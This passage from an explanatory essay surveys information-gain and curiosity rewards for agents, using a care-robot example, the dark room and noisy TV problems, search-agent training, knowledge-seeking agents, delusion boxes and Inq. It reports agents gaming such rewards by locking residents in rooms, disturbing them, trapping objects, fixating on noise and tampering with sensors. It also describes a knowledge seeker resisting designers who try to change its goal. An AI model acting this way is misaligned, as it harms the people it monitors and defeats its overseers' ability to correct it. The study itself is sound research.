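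An entropy reward has the same effect. Suppose no medicine is due, so the value of information is zero, but the robot earns 2 for each bit. Listening earns 2 × 0.36 = 0.72, and using the camera earns 1.44 − 0.5 = 0.94, so a robot that can make only one observation uses the camera. If it can make both, it does better to listen first and use the camera only after a bathroom sound, which earns 1.05 on average. It followed the same policy when it had medicine to deliver, so it films the resident just as often when nobody needs to know where they are.

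Below about 0.56 per bit, the robot would leave the camera off. Above about 2.8, it would use the camera after either sound.

The reward doesn't run out either, because the resident moves. Suppose the resident has a 20% chance of changing rooms every fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes after seeing them, the robot will be only 80% sure which room they are in, and it can earn the same 0.72 bits by checking again. Araya-López and colleagues describe surveillance as a never-ending task, and this reward gives the robot a reason to keep watching the resident indefinitely.

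### When a bonus for information helps

Many designers add an information gain bonus to a task reward. The best-known version comes from *active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience and describes organisms and artificial agents as minimizing a quantity called free energy. An active inference agent chooses actions by their *expected free energy*. With the sign reversed, this works like a reward with two parts. The "pragmatic value" is higher when the agent expects observations it prefers, and the "epistemic value" is its expected information gain.

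A standard POMDP agent doesn't need the second part because it plans for what it might learn and how it would then act, so its calculations already include the value of information. Wei points out that the usual active inference agent plans like the naive care robot, ignoring what it might learn later. The information bonus partly makes up for this.

For the care robot, a bonus of 2.8 per bit closely matches the value of information for the delivery. Listening earns a bonus of 1.00 and has a value of 1, while the camera earns 2.02 and has a value of 2. A naive planner with this bonus would therefore value both observations almost correctly. But the match depends on the delivery. If the medicine becomes urgent and the reward doubles, both values double while the bonuses stay the same. If no medicine is due, both values drop to zero, but the robot still gets its bonuses.

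Wei proves a general result about *regret*, the amount by which an agent's expected total reward falls short of the best possible. For the naive planner, the regret is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ Rₘₐₓ G / (1 − γ)²

and for the agent with the bonus, the limit is lower by

(C + 1) G / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. G is the average information gain when an agent acts optimally. C limits how much the situations each agent reaches can differ from those the optimal agent reaches, and ε measures how much lower the naive planner rates the optimal agent's actions than its own.

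The improvement is fairly small. If Rₘₐₓ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the second term in the naive planner's limit is 90 (C + 1) G, and the bonus removes 10 (C + 1) G. If γ is 0.99, the bonus removes 100 (C + 1) G out of 9,900 (C + 1) G. These are also limits on the worst case, so a smaller limit doesn't prove that the agent with the bonus will do better on a particular task.

The proof also needs some strong assumptions. One is that a new observation raises the task reward by more, on average, than it reduces the information still to be gained. Wei includes this so that information doesn't distract the agent from its task. Another is that every step these agents take has an information gain of at least 2 natural units, or about 2.9 bits. The theorem doesn't cover the care robot, which can never gain more than one bit because it has only two rooms to tell apart.

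When these conditions fail, the agent may collect information at the expense of its task. A designer can reduce the risk by giving the task reward more weight, but Wei notes that the weight needed depends on the environment. A newer "sophisticated" version of active inference has the same risk. It does plan for future changes in belief, so its planning already includes the value of information, but it keeps the bonus, which rewards that value a second time.

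Curtis, Kaelbling and Jain (2022), in *Task-Directed Exploration in Continuous POMDPs for Robotic Manipulation of Articulated Objects*, tested both cases in simulation. In one task, a robot had to put an object into a piece of furniture with doors and drawers. It was unsure how many of the parts moved, but didn't need to know. In two other tasks, it had to open one drawer or one door, and only that part mattered. The researchers also used a harder version of the tiger problem, in which the agent has to wait several times before it hears anything. Scores could range from −10 to 10, and the table gives averages over 100 runs.

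| Task | No bonus | Entropy bonus | Reduce uncertainty first, then act | Bonus for task-relevant certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger with a long wait | −0.02 | 3.95 | 3.96 | 2.31 |
| Put object in furniture | 9.02 | 3.91 | 1.62 | 9.02 |
| Open one drawer | −1.00 | 0.34 | 1.49 | 4.22 |
| Open one door | −1.50 | −0.15 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

In the tiger problem, the planner without a bonus couldn't look far enough ahead to see that waiting was worthwhile, and the entropy bonus made up for that. In the furniture task, the planner without a bonus did the job easily, while the one with an entropy bonus spent time learning about parts it didn't need. The last column shows the researchers' own method, which rewards an observation only if it helps to choose between plans that each wouldn't work in the circumstances the other is meant for.

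### Search agents trained on information gain

Language-model agents that answer questions by searching have a definite task, and the correct answer is usually known during training. Trainers still reward them for gaining information because an agent may make many searches before it answers, and it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which ones helped. *IG-Search*, one of several 2026 papers on the problem, points out that a poor early query can derail everything that follows.

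*A²TGPO* (2026) describes the reward used in IGPO, a widely cited method. After each turn, the trainer calculates the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The reward is the change in this probability during the turn. If the probability starts at 0.10 and goes to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.90 after three searches, the rewards are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.65. The last turn, in which the agent answers, earns the ordinary reward for the result.

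Like the *CIGPO* measure, this reward is negative when the agent moves away from the truth, whereas an entropy reward would reward it for becoming confident in a wrong answer. Before any rescaling during training, the rewards for the individual turns add up to the total change in probability, here 0.80, so the agent can't increase the total just by spreading the same progress over more searches. A ρPOMDP agent, by contrast, receives a reward at every step for as long as it stays certain.

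Researchers disagree about what should do the measuring. In IGPO, the model in training provides the probabilities, but the training algorithm treats them as fixed numbers so that an update can't raise the reward directly by changing them. *CIGPO* uses its fixed reference model instead. *IG-Search* (2026) argues that IGPO's measure mixes up the effects of reasoning, writing a query and retrieving text. IG-Search rewards each search only for the information gained from the retrieved text. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) says that measures based on a model's probabilities may be unreliable. After every search, it has a second model write an answer from the evidence collected so far, scores that answer, and rewards the change in score.

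Other methods use information gain without rewarding the agent for it. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it to decide which practice searches are worth continuing when the trainer can run only a fixed number. *SIGHT* (2026) does something similar and also filters out irrelevant results. It reports higher accuracy than competing methods with less searching, so using information gain in training doesn't have to make an agent search more.

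The evidence that rewarding intermediate steps improves performance is encouraging but hard to interpret. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of rewarding retrieval under matched training conditions. Combining intermediate and final rewards improved overall performance across several benchmarks, but training was affected by both the choice of signal and which steps received the credit. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) compares three such methods with rewarding only the final answer, and says that researchers still don't agree on what drives the improvements in search agents.

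A simpler measure compares the retrieved text with the correct answer. For short answers, *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* checks whether the answer appears word for word in the search results. Retrieving more text can never lower this score, much as an extra observation with no penalty can never lower the expected reward of a ρPOMDP agent. For longer answers, the paper uses a score that depends on how much of the answer the results contain and how much of the retrieved text belongs to the answer, so irrelevant text lowers the reward. But neither score depends on where the text came from, so an answer copied from someone's private messages receives the same reward as the same answer from a public web page.

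## Earning an information reward without learning what was wanted

An agent can earn an information reward without learning anything its designer wanted to know. It can make the world predictable by controlling it, create uncertainty and then remove it, or keep watching something random that nobody could learn to predict.

Control and new uncertainty both pay because an action can change the world. The agent's uncertainty may therefore go up or down before it has observed anything. The observation then lowers the uncertainty, on average, by the information gain:

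expected entropy after observing = entropy after acting − information gain

An agent rewarded for certainty gets more reward when less uncertainty remains after it observes. It can reduce that uncertainty by observing better, but also by acting so that there is little to be uncertain about. An agent rewarded for information gain gets more reward when its observations remove more uncertainty. The gain can never exceed the entropy left after the agent acts and before it observes, so the agent benefits from having plenty of uncertainty to remove.

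### Controlling instead of observing

Suppose again that the care robot earns 1 when it is certain which room the resident is in and 0 when both rooms are equally likely, and that the resident has a 20% chance of changing rooms every fifteen minutes. With only its camera, the robot earns 0.5 after the penalty each time it looks. If the robot can also lock doors, it can wait until the camera shows the resident in the bedroom, lock the bedroom door and leave the camera off. It then earns 1 every fifteen minutes, the most it could earn with any sensor.

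The robot correctly believes that the resident is in the bedroom, and it hasn't fed itself false evidence. A designer who checked its beliefs against the facts would therefore find nothing wrong.

A delivery reward also gives the robot a reason to lock the door, but a weaker one. Each delivery earns 10 when the resident is locked in the bedroom, compared with 9.67 under the best policy of listening and looking. A penalty of just over 0.33 per delivery would remove the advantage. But the robot earns the certainty reward for as long as the door is locked, even when there is no medicine to deliver.

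Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, trained simulated agents using only rewards of this general kind. In one simulation, an agent moves around a grid with an empty room and a room full of moving particles. It sees only a small area around itself, and it can "tag" a particle to stop it permanently. The agent can't easily watch all the particles at once, but after it stops one, it knows that particle's position even when the particle is out of sight. In another simulation, based on the video game Doom, the agent stands in the middle of an arena and can turn and shoot at approaching monsters.

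Rhinehart and colleagues' main reward encourages an agent to keep its beliefs concentrated on a few states over a whole episode. Agents trained with it learned to find and stop the particles and to shoot the monsters, although nobody rewarded them for either. The researchers present this as a success because they wanted a general way to teach agents to control their surroundings.

Their reward gives an agent more reason to interfere than a reward for certainty does. If the resident walks to the bathroom at exactly eight every morning, the care robot can be certain of where the resident is all day without interfering. But the resident still uses two rooms, so a reward for keeping to a few states would favor locking the door anyway. In the Doom arena, a reward for certainty alone still led to some control. The agent trained with it shot monsters, though it killed fewer than an agent rewarded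 for keeping to familiar states.

These were simple simulations, and the designers had given the agents easy ways to stop or shoot things. Rhinehart and colleagues still expect the problem to occur in other settings. They warn that several such robots in one place would probably learn to trap or disable each other. An agent released among living things without safeguards "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimates that cooperating would prevent more uncertainty. Their illustration shows an agent building a fence around a goat so it always knows where the goat is.

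### The dark room

An agent that only has to avoid surprising observations may not need to control anything, because it can go where nothing happens. This is a well-known objection to the free energy principle, which underlies active inference. According to the principle, living things act to avoid surprise, meaning observations that their model of the world makes improbable.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher about an objection to the idea that animals act only to avoid surprise. If that were true, an animal should walk into the nearest dark room and stay there, but real animals play and explore.

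Karl Friston, who developed the theory and speaks as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. The theory is about H(s | m), the average surprise for an agent with model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of the sensory input by itself, which is low in a dark room. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being in the light at any moment and 0.1 to being in the dark. Each moment of light then has a surprise of −log₂ 0.9 = 0.15 bits, and each moment of darkness has 3.3 bits. The dark room therefore stays surprising to this animal even though it never changes. Friston adds that some animals do live in caves, and that their models give darkness a high probability.

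This answers the objection, but it also makes the principle less informative. The theorist Christopher Thornton points out that if an agent can have any model, the principle seems to be true by definition. The philosopher Andy Clark worries that it may be "a little bit too accommodating." Friston and colleagues don't fully settle the matter, though Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms survive because they are fit and count as fit because they survive. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* gives a later version of the reply, in which agents have built-in preferences about what they will observe. For example, people don't expect to spend long periods in the dark, but a bat might.

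The agent's preferences keep it out of the dark room. Evolution gives animals these preferences, but a robot's designer has to write them in. They also have to stay fixed, because an animal that updated its model after a long stay in the dark would find the room less and less surprising.

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents whose expectations do come from recent experience. At each step, the agent earns

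r = log p(s)

where s is the state it has reached and p is a probability distribution fitted to the states it has visited so far in the episode. Familiar states therefore earn more than unfamiliar ones. The agents behaved usefully. In the game Tetris, where blocks pile up unless the player clears them, the agent learned to play without dying, and did as well as an agent trained on the game's real objective. Other agents learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, and a simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Humanoids rewarded for novelty jumped off.

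The agents could also put up with surprise for a while to avoid more of it later. In a maze where enemies chased it, an agent with an added exploration bonus learned to search for doors that moved between episodes, because they led to a room the enemies couldn't enter.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disorderly unless the agent acts. They note that in a static environment, the agent may find a trivial way to keep things familiar, and they expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games. In their tasks, disorder was also bad for the player, since a messy Tetris board is close to a losing one. That may not hold in a care home, where much of the disorder comes from the residents.

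When Rhinehart and colleagues tried the same method on agents that couldn't see the whole environment, the behavior in the dark room thought experiment occurred in practice. The agent often hid in the empty room, where it couldn't see the particles, instead of stopping them. The care robot wouldn't gain anything by hiding from the resident, because its reward depends on its belief about where the resident is. Facing a blank wall would make its observations predictable but that belief less certain.

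### Creating uncertainty in order to remove it

A designer might pay for each fall in entropy instead of paying for certainty itself. If the state never changes, this reward runs out. Let H₀ be the entropy of the agent's first belief and H₁, H₂ and so on the entropy after each observation. If each step earns the fall in entropy since the previous step, then over T steps the agent earns

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_T₋₁ − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

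The total reward is the first entropy minus the last, because the entropies in between cancel. A care robot with a sleeping resident can therefore earn at most its initial 0.72 bits, however often it checks. If it hears a misleading sound from the bathroom, its entropy rises to 0.89 bits and it earns −0.17. Checking the camera then lowers its entropy to zero and earns 0.89, for a total of 0.72. This limit holds only if the designer keeps the negative rewards. If the designer replaced them with zero, the same two observations would earn 0.89.

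The result is different when the state can change and the designer counts the gain only after each change, as Lauri and colleagues do. If H′ₜ is the entropy after the state has changed but before the agent observes anything, the total becomes

Σₜ (H′ₜ − Hₜ) = H₀ − H_T + Σₜ (H′ₜ − Hₜ₋₁)

The last sum is the total uncertainty added between observations. The agent is rewarded for removing uncertainty but not penalized when uncertainty rises, so it can earn more reward by first making itself more uncertain.

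For example, the care robot could run a noisy vacuum cleaner outside the bedroom until the resident gets up, making the resident equally likely to end up in either room. The robot then gains a full bit of information by looking through the camera, instead of 0.72 bits. The table shows the robot's long-run average reward per fifteen minutes, after subtracting the camera penalty, when each bit earns a reward of 1.

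| What the robot does | Reward for certainty | Reward for gain after the resident may have moved | Reward for the fall in entropy over the whole fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the resident | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks | 0.5 | 0.22 | −0.5 |
| Disturbs the resident, then looks | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keeps the door locked | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The certainty reward favors the locked door, while the reward for gain after each move favors disturbing the resident. Rewarding the fall in uncertainty over the whole interval removes the reason to disturb anybody, because the robot loses as much when its uncertainty rises as it earns by bringing it back down. Discounting makes disturbance even less attractive, since the loss comes first. But this reward also gives the robot no reason to keep looking, so it would be useless for surveillance.

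Lauri and colleagues use a different example to argue against rewarding information gain. A robot is uncertain about its own position by *n* bits. Moving fast raises its uncertainty to *n + m* bits, and moving slowly raises it to *n + h*, where *h* is smaller than *m*. Its sensors then remove *k* bits in either case. A penalty on the remaining uncertainty favors moving slowly, because *n + h − k* is less than *n + m − k*. Lauri and colleagues give the information gain as *m − k* for the fast move and *h − k* for the slow one, so a reward for gain would favor the fast move, which is riskier.

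Those gains don't follow from the paper's definition. The entropy is *n + m* after the fast move and *n + m − k* after the observation, so the gain is *k*. The gain for the slow move is also *k*, so a robot rewarded for gain would be indifferent between the two. If the designer measured the gain from before the move, it would be *k − m* for the fast move and *k − h* for the slow one, and the robot would prefer the slow move.

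The example works if the sensor removes more uncertainty when there is more to remove, as sensors often do. With a perfect position sensor, the robot would gain *n + m* bits after the fast move and only *n + h* after the slow one, so it would prefer to move fast. Even indifference to getting lost is a fault in a robot, so Lauri and colleagues have good reason to prefer penalizing uncertainty in their setting. But the same penalty gives a robot that can lock doors a reason to lock them.

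The experimental evidence is clearer for agents preserving uncertainty than for agents creating it. Rhinehart and colleagues also trained agents with information gain as the reward, measured after each change of state. These agents found the moving particles and watched them but didn't stop them. In the Doom arena, an agent turned until a monster was close, then kept swinging its camera back and forth across it. The monster's erratic movements kept the information gain high, and shooting the monster would have ended those movements.

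In a third simulation, an agent shared a room with a bouncing box that it could freeze. An agent rewarded for both familiar states and information gain tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so that the box bounced between the wall and the agent at every step. The researchers hypothesize that the agent left the box some movement because the movement gave it more information gain. They also say that an agent rewarded for information gain may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, though they don't report one doing so. Removing a control action may therefore not be enough to prevent control, since the agent trapped the box just by standing in the way.

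### When sensing can't change the state

An agent can't hold fixed or disturb what it is trying to learn about if its actions have no effect on it. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) reviews a large group of such problems. In these, a program must predict something about a case, such as a patient's diagnosis, and chooses which facts to collect before it does. Each fact has a cost, and the program can stop and answer at any point. In the model, ordering a test reveals something about the patient but never changes the patient.

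The entropy after acting is therefore the same as before, and the program's gains can't add up to more than its uncertainty at the start. A common rule in this field scores each possible test by

information gain about the diagnosis − α × cost of the test

where α sets how much costs matter. The program stops when no test has a positive score. This rule looks only one step ahead, so it can miss two tests that are useless separately but decisive together. It gives the program no reason to make the patient's condition more or less predictable, however. Aronsson and colleagues point out that in this setting, earning more reward goes along with reducing uncertainty, which isn't true of POMDPs in general.

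Designers need to check the assumption that tests don't affect the patient, because some real tests do. Tests can still be harmful when the assumption holds. The survey notes that some of the facts a program can collect are invasive or private.

The shopping-mall cameras are an intermediate case. The shoppers move on their own, so the system can keep earning rewards, but it can't increase those rewards by changing how much people move.

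### Noise that never becomes predictable

The agents discussed so far know how the world works and are unsure only about its current state. Many learning agents start without that knowledge, so designers reward them for exploring in ways that should improve a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses the term "curiosity" for rewards based on the model's errors, its uncertainty or its progress in learning.

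Such a model can be uncertain because it lacks data or because what it predicts is random. More data would lower the first kind of uncertainty, called *reducible* or epistemic, but not the second, called *irreducible* or aleatoric. A care robot that has just arrived can't predict when the resident gets up, but after a month it may predict this quite well. If the resident plays a board game every evening, the robot will be no better at predicting the dice rolls after a year.

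The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's prediction error, which doesn't distinguish between randomness and things the agent has yet to learn. Suppose an agent watches a coin and records heads as 1 and tails as 0. A well-trained model predicts 0.5 and is off by 0.5 on every toss, so the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per toss for as long as it watches. It receives almost no reward from an ordinary hallway after a few visits. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) also lists missing information, a model that is too simple and failed training as sources of error. Prediction error is a good guide to where the agent should explore only when it comes from a lack of data.

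Researchers have known about this since the early 1990s and call it the "noisy TV" problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent can't stop watching a television full of static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran a real version of the experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had first trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward, often with good results. One version of the agent outscored random play in about three-quarters of 48 Atari games, though the points sometimes had little to do with what it was doing. When curious agents played both sides of two-player Pong, their rallies eventually became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

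Burda and colleagues didn't see the noisy TV problem in these games, so they built a maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

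The problem can also affect a reward for information gain if the designer includes the noise in the state. For example, a robot might have to keep track of everything in a lounge, including a television that switches at random between eight channels. It gains 3 bits whenever it looks at the television, but at most 1 bit by finding out which of two rooms the resident is in.

One early remedy was to ignore whatever the agent can't affect. The world model then predicts only the features of a scene that help identify the agent's last action, which should exclude static on a distant screen. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own action now produces the noise. Burda and colleagues used this kind of agent in their maze, and the television slowed it down too.

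*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* changes the prediction target to the output of a fixed neural network with random weights for the agent's latest observation. The same observation always produces the same output, so the target has no randomness. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* instead has the model estimate how noisy each outcome is and subtracts that estimate from the reward.

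Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another approach in 1991, which rewards *learning progress*, the fall in the model's error, instead of the error itself. The agent then earns nothing on average from the coin once the model predicts 0.5, because the error stops falling. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) presents a version in which a second network predicts how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The reward is that prediction minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale.

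They compared it with other methods in a simulated car that moves back and forth in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent earned a reward for | Without noise | With noise |
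|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features that the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress held up best with noise, but without noise it explored less than some of the other methods. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation for learning progress was 14.6 percentage points).

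Hou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Without noise, an agent rewarded for getting far from places it had already seen did best, visiting 1,276. When one wall showed random static, the learning-progress agent did best, visiting 1,434. It also did best, visiting 1,340, in a version where a random photograph replaced the agent's view whenever it stood still.

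Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, take the idea further. Their reward is

current prediction error − error expected to remain after training

For the coin, the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. A second network, the critic, estimates the remaining error from the world model's error after each update. The critic can learn faster than the world model because it only has to learn how hard an event is to predict, not what will happen. Schmidhuber's two rewards are special cases of this one. Rewarding raw error is equivalent to assuming that no error will remain, while rewarding progress uses the error after a single update as the estimate.

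In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, agents using the method learned a more accurate world model, and learned it faster, than agents rewarded for raw error, for reaching rarely visited places or for error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Bhaskara and Wang studied only methods that need a single model, so they didn't compare the method with rewarding disagreement among several models, its closest rival in the car experiment.

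*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this history as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand." That makes static and dice much less attractive, but it doesn't direct the agent toward anything its designer wants to know. A care robot rewarded for learning progress would earn reward by learning to predict when a resident gets up at night to use the bathroom. Once it could predict those times, disturbing the resident's routine would give it something new to learn, if its reward counts only the fall in error after each update.

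## Agents that want only knowledge

A *knowledge-seeking agent* has only one goal, to find out how its environment works, so everything it does comes from the information reward. Theorists can define this goal exactly, and learning progress and the other curiosity rewards are practical stand-ins for it. Nobody can build the ideal agent, because it would have to consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, but researchers can prove how it would behave.

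The idea grew out of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximizes its expected reward. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the whole world as well as possible, so the agent needs no teacher. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on agents of this family, mentions as one attraction that the amount an agent has learned is objective once somebody has fixed the possible environments and their starting weights, whereas rewards are arbitrary.

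### Two ways to count knowledge

The agent keeps a list of possible environments. Environment *i* has a weight wᵢ, the agent's current probability that it is the real one. For any plan the agent might follow, environment *i* also gives a probability pᵢ(e) to each sequence of observations e. The agent's own forecast is the weighted average:

ξ(e) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(e)

Orseau's original agent is *entropy-seeking*. It picks the plan whose observations it is least able to predict:

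entropy-seeking value = −Σₑ ξ(e) log₂ ξ(e)

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced an *information-seeking* agent. It picks the plan that should tell it most about which environment is real:

information-seeking value = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₑ pᵢ(e) log₂ [pᵢ(e) ÷ ξ(e)]

This is information gain applied to the weights. It equals the entropy-seeking value minus the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in.

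Suppose a newly arrived care robot thinks a storeroom door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. It can try the door or watch the lounge television with its eight random channels.

| Action | Entropy-seeking value | Information-seeking value |
|---|---|---|
| Try the door | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Watch the television | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The two agents behave the same way in environments with no randomness, which are the kind Orseau designed the first agent for. In other environments, the first agent is attracted to noise, as other curious agents are. Orseau acknowledged this to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*.

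Small details of the definition can matter. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which the environment may end before the next observation. The agent considers two environments equally likely. Action A produces an observation 10% of the time, and that observation identifies the environment. Action B produces one 50% of the time, but it is the same in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it. An entropy seeker that uses these raw probabilities values A at 0.43 bits and B at 0.5, so it picks B.

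Leike and Hutter avoid this by rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. A is then worth 1 bit and B nothing. But the rescaled calculation leaves out the chance that the environment ends, so the agent picks A, which ends it 90% of the time.

Leike and Hutter report theorems showing that both agents end up doing as well as possible by their own measures in any deterministic computable environment. The information seeker also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never do. For example, a robot that seeks only reward might never learn what happens when the fire door is opened, because it never has a good enough reason to open it.

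Orseau and colleagues also prove that the information seeker avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. The agent values learning, and in a trap where every action has the same result, it could predict everything perfectly and so would have nothing more to learn. It would have no reason to stay in the dark room either.

### Knowledge seekers in a maze

In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) built approximate versions of these agents and ran them in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. An agent could sense only which neighboring tiles were walls and what reward it had just received. It lost 1 for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile, which looked like any other, held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 three times out of four. The researchers compared the information seeker with two slightly different entropy seekers.

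In one set of runs, the agents knew the layout of the maze but not where the dispenser was. Once they found it, they had nothing left to learn, and only its payouts remained unpredictable. The entropy seekers stayed on the dispenser to watch the payouts. The information seeker wandered at random, because every action was now equally worthless to it.

An entropy seeker on the dispenser collects an average reward of 75 per step, before any other rewards or penalties. A well-informed reward maximizer would stay on the same tile, so an observer could easily confuse the two.

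In the other runs, the agents also had to learn which tiles were walls and which might hold a dispenser. With more to learn, all three explored more, and the information seeker explored much more than the other two. In the run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it found the dispenser early, kept walking, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. It was still learning a little from revisiting tiles, because each visit refined its estimates. The maze contained no people to disturb or objects to break, so the experiment couldn't test how far such an agent would go to learn something.

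### The delusion box

The care robot that locks the bedroom door earns its certainty reward by controlling the resident, but it might not need the lock if it could tamper with its own sensors. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagine a *delusion box*, a device between the environment and the agent that alters observations in whatever way the agent programs it to. They ask what four ideal agents would do with one.

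| Agent | What it is after | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Shows itself the maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal | Shows itself those observations as soon as possible |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Lets the real observations through |

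The reward-seeking agent only has to be confident enough that the box exists. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and it expects an average of r without the box, a probability of 1/(2 − r) is enough, or about 67% when r is 0.5.

The knowledge seeker gains nothing from the delusion box because it writes the box's program and so knows in advance what the box will show. As Orseau told Muehlhauser, knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment." Ring and Orseau measure the agent's ignorance by the total weight of the environments that still fit its history. Invented observations can at best convince the agent that it is in some environment with a delusion box, and it needs real observations to find out which one.

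Ring and Orseau call these "arguments" rather than proofs. Their argument about the knowledge seeker applies to a version that already knows its environment when it plans, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly eventually. Its conclusion is only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*. It also doesn't rule out self-deception by noise, which Orseau later said one could regard as a kind of delusion.

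They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for an artificial general intelligence. That is reasonable if the only worry is that an agent will cheat, but cheating can be safer for everyone else. A reward-seeking robot with a delusion box can get all its reward from the box, so it needs nothing from the residents unless they threaten the box. An information-seeking robot can't be satisfied with made-up pictures of the bathroom, so it has a reason to keep the real camera running.

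A knowledge-seeking agent would also be hard to correct. Ring and Orseau consider environments that can rewrite the agent's code, which in effect makes the agent mortal. Under some simplifying assumptions, the reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like one whose sole aim is to keep its code unchanged. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't have survival as its sole aim, because staying intact teaches it nothing. But to go on learning, it still has to protect its code, including from designers who want to give it a different goal.

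### Inq, a reward seeker that explores

Most designers want an agent to do a job, and knowledge seeking can also serve as the exploring part of such an agent. AIXI needs the help, because it can settle on a mediocre option and never discover a better one. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. When Inq isn't exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. When it explores, it follows part of an "expedition", a plan for the next m steps with the highest expected information gain. It takes the next step of an m-step expedition that could have begun k steps ago with probability

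min{1 ÷ (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η sets how strongly it responds to information. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. One-step expeditions get at most 1/2, two-step expeditions at most 1/6 between them, and three-step expeditions at most 1/12. The second term makes exploration fade as the agent runs out of things to learn. Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition, so a ten-step one needs ten separate random choices in its favor.

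Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is *strongly asymptotically optimal*. In every computable environment, with probability 1, Inq's expected future reward from its current position approaches the highest that any agent could achieve from there. Before this proof, nobody knew whether an agent could do this.

The proof relies on Inq's initial uncertainty being finite, which means Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. Its probability of exploring therefore falls to zero. But Inq always has some chance of following any expedition that would still teach it something, so by the time exploration fades, its forecasts are accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of steps. The proof also requires that Inq doesn't plan further and further ahead over time.

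The guarantee covers only what the agent can still achieve from where it is. A robot that has fallen down an elevator shaft and can no longer move counts as optimal, because no other robot could do better in its position.

### Why trying everything is fatal

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

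They assume that the true environment has "No Heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly perfect reward forever. They then show that in any situation that keeps coming up, the agent must try every computable plan infinitely often.

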